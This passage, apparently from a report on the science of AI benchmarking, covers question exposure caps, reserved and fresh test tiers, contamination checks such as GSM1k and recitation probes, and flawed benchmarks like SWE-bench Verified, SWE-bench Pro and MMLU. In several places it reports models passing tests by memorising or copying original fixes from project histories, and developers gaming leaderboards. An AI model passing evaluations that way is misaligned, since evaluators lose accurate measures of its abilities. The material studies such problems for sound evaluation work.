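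Hardt thinks training on web data threatens those rankings too, because a worse model may have been better prepared for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This should reduce the advantage of models already trained on the test's format. It seems less likely to help with memorised answers, since training other models on similar questions doesn't teach them the test's answers. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial model unless the company allows it.

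He also warns that in rankings that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), his position in October 2026 was that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

### How exam boards ration questions

Exam boards have been limiting how often questions are used for longer, and they usually set a separate limit for each one. In a computerised adaptive test, the software picks each question to suit the candidate's performance so far. Without a limit, it would keep choosing the most informative questions, and candidates would soon share them.

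In 1985, Sympson and Hetter, two researchers working for the US Navy, proposed a widely used way to limit how many candidates see each question. The exam board sets a maximum exposure rate, say 20% of candidates, and simulates many exams to find how often the software would choose each question. If it would choose a question for 80% of candidates, the board gives that question a pass probability of 0.25. During a real exam, each time the software chooses that question, it draws a random number, shows the question a quarter of the time and otherwise moves on to the next best one. The original question then reaches 0.25 × 80% = 20% of candidates. Because blocking one question makes the software choose others more often, the board repeats the simulation until the rates settle. Boards also retire questions that too many people have seen, or rest them for a while.

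An evaluator could do the same with a bank of 5,000 items by drawing a random 500 for each run, giving each item a 10% chance of exposure per run. But most exam candidates sit the test once or twice and forget much of it, whereas a company can keep every question that reaches its servers. After seven runs, it would have seen about 52% of the bank (1 − 0.9⁷). Exposure caps would slow this, but the evaluator would have to apply them to each company's models combined. She would also compare models less precisely, because they would answer different questions and one might draw an easier set.

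### Tests that evaluators use once

The strictest limit is a single use, though one use can score many models. Kaggle's private split works this way. If 100 teams fix and submit their models before anyone sees a result, 500 fresh items give the 9.1-point margin from the first table.

New annual exams offer a similar opportunity. The AIME mathematics exam has two new 15-question papers each year, and an evaluator can be confident that a model whose training ended before the exam has not seen the questions. But with only 30 questions and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 7.3 points, so one year's exam can't tell two good models apart.

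When the data company Scale AI launched its SEAL leaderboards in 2024, it said it would list a model only if its developer had not encountered the prompts before. This rule addresses both returned scores and the exposure of prompts through the developer's servers. It also means that the evaluator needs new prompts to test the developer's next model on equal terms.

Using each test set only once makes scores less precise, even when questions are cheap to write. With 5,000 items, an evaluator could score 100 models fixed in advance to within 2.9 points. If she divided the items into ten sets of 500 and gave each set to ten models, the margin would be 9.1 points at the same overall confidence. Dividing the items is worthwhile only if she expects reuse or leakage to distort the scores by more than the added error.

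A steady supply of new items does not guarantee progress either. In some "dynamic" benchmarks, researchers collect new items that current models find hard, train better models on them and repeat the process. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

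### Choosing a limit

In these formulas, the number of uses is the number of scores that reach someone who can act on them. An evaluator who runs a model 100 times on her own server and tells nobody adds nothing to this number, but if she publishes one score and the developer changes the model in response, that score counts as one use.

A more realistic starting point than the worst case is an ordinary developer who tests several equally good versions and reports the best score. The table shows how far that score exceeds the true success rate on average, when the true rate is 80% and the test has 500 items. In the last column, the chance errors in any two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure for versions that make many of the same mistakes.

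| Versions scored | Independent luck | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |

An evaluator who tolerates 2 points of inflation should stop at about five scores per developer if the versions are very different, or about 100 if they are very similar. She can estimate the correlation between versions from their item-by-item results, so she could start with a low limit and raise it if the versions prove similar. Using the Ladder would allow more scores. A developer who games the scores can inflate them by more than the table shows; the coin-flip attacker gained 10 points with 100 submissions.

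This kind of limit controls only the overfitting that comes from returned scores. It can't protect against leaked content, because a model that has trained on the answers may get an inflated score on its first run. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave leaked training data and faulty tests as the reasons for dropping that set of coding tasks, and counting scores would have revealed neither problem.

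## Checking for drift with reserved and fresh items

An evaluator can check for leaks by comparing scores on a benchmark's familiar questions with scores on questions the models have never seen. She can hold some questions back from the start or write new ones later. Either way, she has to work out how much of the difference in scores is due to chance or to the unseen questions being harder.

### Three tiers of test items

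The BIPM divided its kilograms into groups with very different amounts of use, and an evaluator can do the same with test items. Suppose she draws 1,000 items from her defined population and deals them at random into three sets:

| Tier | Items | Use | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | Every model, with published scores | The limited set, three times a year |
| Limited | 300 | Three times a year, on a few leading models | The reserved set, every two years |
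| Reserved | 200 | Every two years, or after a suspected leak | Newly written items |

Assigning items at random makes the public and reserved sets equally hard on average. Writing the reserved items later or putting the best items in the public set removes that advantage.

The tiers also have to differ in exposure. If she sends the limited set to every company's servers three times a year, it may leak almost as badly as the routine set. She could announce only whether the gap between the sets is within her tolerance, to avoid giving developers another score to tune to.

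### Estimating drift from a gap

Suppose that after two years a new model scores 81% on the 500 routine items and 72% on the 200 reserved ones. The gap is 9 points, and its standard error combines the sampling errors of the two scores:

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

A 95% interval for the drift runs from about 2 to 16 points. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the routine score is inflated, but the inflation could be too small to matter or large enough to make the score useless. The evidence is stronger if the gap widens from one check to the next, because a gap caused by an unlucky draw of items would have been there from the start.

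The gap alone doesn't prove drift, because the reserved items may be harder. To check, she can run models whose training ended before she published the routine items, since those models can't have learned either set. Suppose one of them scores 60% on the routine items and 54% on the reserved ones. Difficulty then seems to account for 6 points of the 9-point gap, leaving 3 points of drift.

That estimate is much less certain than the original gap. The older model's gap has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the standard error of the 3-point estimate is about 5.5 points if the two models' errors are independent. It is lower if the same items are hard for both models, and she can reduce it further by averaging over several older models.

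Subtracting percentage points is also crude when the older model is much weaker. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the older model's scores differ by 0.245. Applying the same difference to the new model's 81% predicts a reserved score of about 77%, so difficulty accounts for only 4 points and drift for 5. She should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Comparison with a clean baseline matters in practice. The 2026 audit *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compared scores on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, paraphrasing had changed the difficulty, and the audit warns that a careless reader of the raw gap would have mistaken this for contamination. After correcting for difficulty, it found contamination that could distort rankings in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark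 combinations. It measured each model relative to a reference, so it could not detect inflation that was the same for all models.

### How many reserved items are enough?

The table assumes 500 routine items, a true success rate of 80% on both sets and the usual 5% significance level.

| Reserved items | Standard error of the gap | Drift that she has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 points | 17 points |
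| 200 | 3.3 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 2,000 | 2.0 points | 6 points |

Adding reserved items soon stops helping because the 500 routine items alone contribute 1.8 points of error. The buyer in the uncertainty budget, who could tolerate about 2.4 points of drift, would need roughly 4,400 items in each set, and few benchmarks are that large. Testing more new models on the same items doesn't solve the problem either, since an unusually easy set of routine items raises all their scores.

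FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how little a small reserved set can reveal. (Its "Tiers" are levels of difficulty, not of exposure.) OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Its model GPT-5.4 Pro had these results:

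| Problems | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with no overfitting or a lot of it. In Tier 4, the model scored 30 points higher on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which was not quite large enough a difference to rule out chance.

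An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 50% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly reported no evidence of overfitting. That isn't much reassurance, because the same gap in two models suggests that the held-out problems are easier, which could hide some overfitting. Models from other companies would make a good baseline because those companies don't have OpenAI's access. If their models also do 30 points better on the held-out problems, the difference is due to difficulty.

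### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

An evaluator who reserved no items can write new ones that imitate the originals. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on an imitation called GSM1k. Annotators working for Scale AI looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 new problems, 1,205 remained after checks for correctness and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

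Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the two sets were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak, because models this limited probably failed most of the problems in either set.

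The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points, roughly five times the standard error for sets of this size. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a large gap didn't mean that a model had only memorised answers.

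Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that the questions had leaked into their training data. But one of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its training had revealed the right chains of reasoning without including the questions. A fresh copy can therefore expose overfitting that a search for leaked text would miss.

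Zhang and colleagues also set a retirement rule in advance. They promised to publish GSM1k when three open models of separate origin scored 95% on it, or in June 2025, whichever came first. They also held back a few extra problems that had passed all the checks, in case the set leaked when they sent it to companies' servers to test commercial models.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives much more direct evidence about GSM8K from tests of base models, which developers have not yet tuned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems word for word, with their answers, although none of these were in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 0.8%. When the researchers gave ERNIE no credit for the problems it had recited,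 its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower figure is a lower bound on its ability, since it could probably have solved some of those problems without having memorized them.

Testing whether a model can recite a hidden question avoids the problem of difficulty, because a model can't work out the question's exact wording. But the test requires a model that outsiders can run without restrictions, and exact matching misses paraphrases and translations.

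### SWE-bench Pro's three sets

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has separate sets built in. As Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, explain, its 1,865 programming tasks come from real changes to 41 code repositories:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone can download it |
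| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Private, for later checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 repositories from startups | Private, with published scores |

The open-source code carries licences that should discourage companies from training commercial models on it. This is a legal barrier and does nothing to stop a web crawler. The commercial code was never public, so it gives better protection, and every model that Deng and colleagues tested on both sets did worse on it:

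| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |

The public scores in this table come from runs limited to $2 per task, which probably match the commercial runs more closely. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in the paper's main public results, and using that figure would widen its gap to 26 points. A mismatch in test conditions can easily be larger than the drift an evaluator is looking for.

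Deng and colleagues tested the models before publishing the benchmark, so these gaps are not evidence that it had leaked. The models could have been trained on the public repositories' code, but not on the rewritten task descriptions. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of business code. The 2025 gaps are most useful as a baseline. If a later model of similar strength has a gap of 20 points under the same conditions, the increase can't be due to difficulty.

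The held-out set is a closer match for the public one, but it comes from different repositories, and success rates ranged from below 10% to above 50% depending on the repository. If the average success rates of repositories had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the difference between the averages of 11 and 12 repositories would have a standard error of about 6 points, nearly three times the error calculated from the number of tasks alone. Running the 2025 models on both sets would remove most of this error. This is best done early, because nobody can test old models once companies withdraw them.

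### Private and regularly renewed sets

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, has come closest to the three-tier design. In its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, each puzzle asks the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The benchmark has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the semi-private puzzles go to commercial models and carry some risk of leakage, while the private ones are in theory free of it.

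According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the private set is safe because competitors' programs run on machines with no internet connection, for at most 12 hours. This rules out the leading commercial models, which run only on their owners' servers, so an evaluator can't use the best-protected puzzles to check the scores that attract the most attention.

The public and semi-private sets are also hard to compare. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built from commercial models that solved 76.1% of the public puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. With 120 puzzles in each set, the 3.2-point gap has a standard error of 5.6 points. To protect the puzzles, the semi-private run also had to use services that kept no data. Land found that this restriction lowered accuracy, so it may explain some of the gap.

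The successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses small video games whose rules the player has to discover. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. In July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reported near-ceiling scores on the public games but cautioned that only the public set was saturated, because newer models might have been trained on those games. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With ARC Prize's standard software, its best score was 62.7%. Familiarity with the 25 public games can't explain the higher score, but comparing results between sets requires using the same software for both.

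Some comparisons find no drift. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private items. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public items. This is good evidence against a leak that helped particular models, but weaker evidence against one that helped them all. Such ability scales usually estimate an item's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model has memorised looks easy.

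Evaluators can keep adding new items instead of guarding old ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes two examples in programming. SWE-rebench continually extracts new tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training ended. DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks, and its creators kept the solutions out of the public repositories.

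Newly written tasks don't stay fresh for long. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%, respectively. The researchers suggest overfitting, but the similar drops of 13 and 16 points could also mean that the changes made the tasks harder. Testing models that predate DeepSWE would help distinguish between these explanations.

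### Training that raises scores on every tier

Suppose a model's public score is its general ability *a*, plus a gain *t* from practising the task type, plus a gain *m* from memorised answers. Its reserved score is *a* + *t*. Subtracting the reserved score from the public score leaves *m*, so the gap does not measure *t*, however large *t* is. Contamination that the BIPM's kilograms had in common cancelled in the same way when they were compared with each other.

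*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers can produce a large *t* without seeing any private puzzles. They ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the training data covers the task type so densely that few private puzzles are really new. ARC Prize believes this has happened to its first two benchmarks, deliberately or not.

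Its published evidence is suggestive. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain numbers, but its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the benchmark's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The model had clearly learned the format, but this doesn't show how many points that was worth, and anyone can learn the codes from the public data. The winners of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles but scored only 24% on the private set, so practice on the task type does not guarantee a high score.

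Even an ordinary leak can raise reserved scores. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models that had seen test items with models that had not. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, the two kinds of model differed on uncontaminated tests as well as contaminated ones. On mathematics, the extra difference on the contaminated test shrank as models grew, and became negative. A substantial leak can therefore leave only a small gap between tiers.

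As with Cursor's training data, whether *t* counts as drift depends on the reference tasks. If those tasks are unfamiliar problems of any kind, not just grid puzzles, the score has drifted on every tier, and the evaluator needs newly written tasks of another form to detect the drift.

ARC-AGI-3 was such a test. In early 2026 Land's system solved 72.9% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, yet in March the best AI systems scored below 1% on the new games. People can solve everything in both benchmarks, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to difficulty alone. But the games also require exploration and planning, which the puzzles don't, so the drop can't be used to measure *t*.

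A better-controlled comparison would have people attempt the old and new tasks under the same conditions. If their success rate stays the same while the models' falls, the new tasks are probably not just harder. The human baseline also has to stay comparable. ARC Prize first measured ARC-AGI-3 players against the second-best human, but luck influenced that figure too much, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who finished each level. Such a change alters every model's score even if the models stay the same.

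Mathematicians can test models on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026. A model has to produce a proof that a computer can check, whereas the older FrontierMath asks for a specific answer. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by late October had a knowledge cutoff later than June, so their successes can't have come from leaked solutions. The results are also a useful check on GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI announced as saturation. But the benchmark loses an item each time someone publishes a proof, and people or AI systems have already solved 17 of the problems.

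### The costs of keeping items private

Every run on a commercial model exposes reserved items to the company that hosts it, so an evaluator could ration them. With 2,000 reserved items, she could show each company 500 different items at each of four checks, but each check would have only an 80% chance of detecting 7 points of drift. A contract that forbids the company from keeping the data helps if the company honours it, though it may also change the result, as it did for Land.

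Researchers have also suggested that a trusted third party could hold the test and run the models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes instead that creators release data in a form that evaluators can use but models can't learn from.

Ownership can also complicate the use of reserved items. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of FrontierMath's problems, including a 50-problem holdout for which it was to receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding only the solutions is weak protection, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to answer them. Epoch AI also acknowledged that many of the problem writers had not known that an AI company was paying for the problems.

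Outsiders can't check private items for mistakes. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Only twelve of the 338 remaining problems are public. Scores rose across the board after the corrections, though the models' ranking stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

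Such errors can also distort a check for drift. Suppose 10% of reserved items have wrong answer keys, but users have corrected the keys for the public items. A model with a true success rate of 80% will then score about 72% on the reserved set and 80% on the public set, the same gap that a leak could produce.

As a partial remedy, evaluators can publish evidence about private items without publishing the items. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the results of audits and leakage checks, any unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on the items found to be cleaner.

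## Repairing, replacing or withdrawing a benchmark, and treating its past scores

When a working weight fails a check, a laboratory can correct its value, replace it or withdraw it. The laboratory then has to deal with everyone who relied on the old value. Evaluators have much the same options when a benchmark fails. The right choice depends partly on whether the benchmark has deteriorated or was faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding tasks that OpenAI dropped in February 2026, had both problems.

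### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else. Some of these tests rejected correct changes, so OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers, and in August 2024 it released a selection of 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key component of one of the company's risk levels, so the scores also mattered for safety decisions.

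By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

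- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that gave the function any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

That makes 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record. This ceiling is approximate, because some of the 82 tasks may be very difficult rather than flawed, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the 500 tasks.

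A model can also get past the ceiling by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

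OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from only the task's ID. OpenAI said models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

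### Which limit would have fired?

The tests were just as flawed in August 2024 as in February 2026, so this fault is like a measurement standard being issued with a wrong value on its certificate. Memorisation is closer to drift, although it also began early, because the fixes were public before the benchmark existed. The table shows how the limits and checks from earlier sections would probably have worked.

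| Limit or check | When it would have fired | Problem it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on scored runs | Never, because anyone could download the tasks | Neither |
| Yearly review with an audit of failed tasks | August 2025, with the top score at about 75% | Flawed tests |
| Memory probe of each leading model | At the first model that could recite a fix | Memorisation |
| Comparison with reserved tasks | When memorisation had added several points | Memorisation |
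| Plateau in the top score | Around the start of 2026 | Either, without showing which |

The plateau prompted OpenAI to investigate. A yearly audit would have found the flawed tests about six months sooner, but only if someone had read the tasks. A reserved set would have missed the flawed tests. If the reserved tasks had the same share of flaws, a model that had not memorized the public fixes would fail flawed tasks at the same rate in both sets. A model that had memorized the fixes would pass some flawed public tasks but fail the flawed reserved ones, and the gap between its scores would reveal the memorization.

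OpenAI inspected the tasks before release but missed the flaws. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, had errors. The 2026 audit had an advantage over the original inspection because a strong model's repeated failures showed which tasks to suspect. Any new benchmark would therefore benefit from a second inspection soon after the first strong results.

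The tests were too lenient as well as too strict. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. METR cautions that the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Still, measured against work that a maintainer would accept at the first attempt, a 60% score would correspond to only about 30%. The errors from lenient and strict tests do not necessarily cancel out.

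### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

MMLU's wrong answer keys are purely a defect. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, partly by using an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

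Unanimous disagreement finds only some of the errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, and the 12 models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the originals, or 40%. Yue and Vance found another 29 errors among questions that MMLU-Redux hadn't covered. If the models detected 40% of the errors there too, those questions contain about 72 wrong keys, which would bring the total to about 157, or 2.9% of the questions.

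*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys. It also noted that wrong keys can reveal memorisation. A model that works out the right answer will be marked wrong on such a question, so one that gives the official wrong answer may have learned it from the test.

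Suppose an evaluator has 80 four-option questions with wrong answer keys. A model that guesses at random will match about 20 of the keys, with a standard deviation of about 4, and a model that usually answers correctly will match fewer. If a model matches 40, it has probably been exposed to the test, unless its answers reflect the same common misconception as the keys. The evaluator should remove these questions from the score but keep them, with their original keys, to check for leaks.

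### Removing items and correcting scores

Removing flawed items is the repair that takes the least work, and it often changes little except the level of the scores. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question-answering, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, rechecked every objection and upheld 125. Dropping those questions raised all 12 models' scores by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged.

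A low error rate is not a good enough reason to leave errors in a benchmark, because a few bad questions can decide the ranking when models' scores are bunched near the top of the scale. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that revising the 88 flawed questions in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

Auditing only the questions that models get wrong also makes the corrected scores too high, because it finds wrong answer keys that lowered the models' scores but misses wrong keys that the models happened to match. The medical audit partly guarded against this by including 60 randomly chosen questions on which every model's answer had matched the key.

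The evaluator needs each model's result on each item, because the overall score doesn't show how many sound items the model passed. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a published score of 80%. If all 400 were sound, it solved 400 of the 418 sound tasks, or 96%. If 31 of the 400 were flawed tasks that it passed from memory, it solved 369 of the 418, or 88%.

An evaluator that has stored the models' answers can fix a grading fault without running the models again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, found that a 60-second time limit on the coding test SciCode was failing slow but correct programs. It raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results under a new version number.

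Correcting for drift is much harder. The BIPM could apply a micrograms-per-year correction to its kilograms because it could later check the correction against cleaned standards. The evaluator who compared routine and reserved items in the previous section estimated 3 points of drift with a standard error of about 5.5. Subtracting 3 points from every score would make the results look more precise than they are and penalise models that had never seen the answers.

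Removing items because they are too easy, unlike removing broken ones, changes the reference tasks. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis began using 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40. If it also solved the other 30, its score on the full set would be 84%. Both figures are valid, but plotting them on one line would show a 12-point decline in a model that hadn't changed.

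### Lowering a benchmark's weight

An organisation that combines many benchmarks can let the bad ones fade out. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, proposed a weight with three factors, each scaled from 0 to 1:

*w* = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models of the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of recent models with a score on the benchmark, and recency is higher when the newest models have one. The weight is the product of these three factors, so a low value on any of them lowers it. For example, a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. As the best models' scores converge, the weight approaches zero without anyone having to announce a retirement.

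This weighting works well for saturated benchmarks. Hudson expects it to suppress contaminated ones too, but a leak that raises only one model's score widens the spread and so increases the benchmark's weight. Broken items can have the same effect when some models guess what a faulty test requires and others don't. The coverage factor also favours popular benchmarks, which are more likely to have leaked. Lowering the weight is reasonable for a benchmark that has become uninformative, but one whose scores are wrong needs a separate check.

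### A replacement with its own defects

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, which the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the web forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the required function. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. In another case, the tests came from a version of the code with a known bug, so a correct solution would fail. The post also criticises the lists of requirements in the task descriptions for often giving away details of the original solution that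 the tests don't check. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion more than four months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

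The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with so many broken tasks. Some faults make tasks easier, and the engineers chose one of these, weak tests, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves 24.7% with faults that should block or mislead a correct solution, which implies a maximum score of about 75%, or 77% on the agents' figures. The best model therefore passed at least 26 tasks that should have stopped it on the agents' figures, or 37 on the engineers'.

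The model may have guessed what the tests required or copied the solution, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's retraction to 8 July 2026, the day before the company released GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that also decides which tests count has a conflict of interest, but the independent audit had found much the same faults.

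A small inspection before the recommendation would have been enough. Suppose an evaluator tolerates up to 10% broken tasks, checks 100 tasks chosen at random, and rejects the benchmark if 16 or more are broken. She would wrongly reject a benchmark with exactly 10% broken tasks about 4% of the time, and would reject one with 30% broken tasks more than 99.9% of the time. Laboratories check a new standard before they put it into service, and evaluators could do the same for a benchmark by carefully reading 100 of its tasks.

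### Criteria and a process for withdrawal

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, set out when and how to stop using a benchmark. They list seven grounds:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, such as a test in which most items have the same answer
- a high rate of annotation errors
- an obsolete task, such as making words from a bag of letters
- assumptions that no longer hold, for instance that finding one fact in a long document represents real document work
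- semantic drift, when the meaning of a task or its labels changes over time

Statistical bias and annotation errors are usually present from the start, while the other grounds mostly develop later, so the list covers more than a use limit does.

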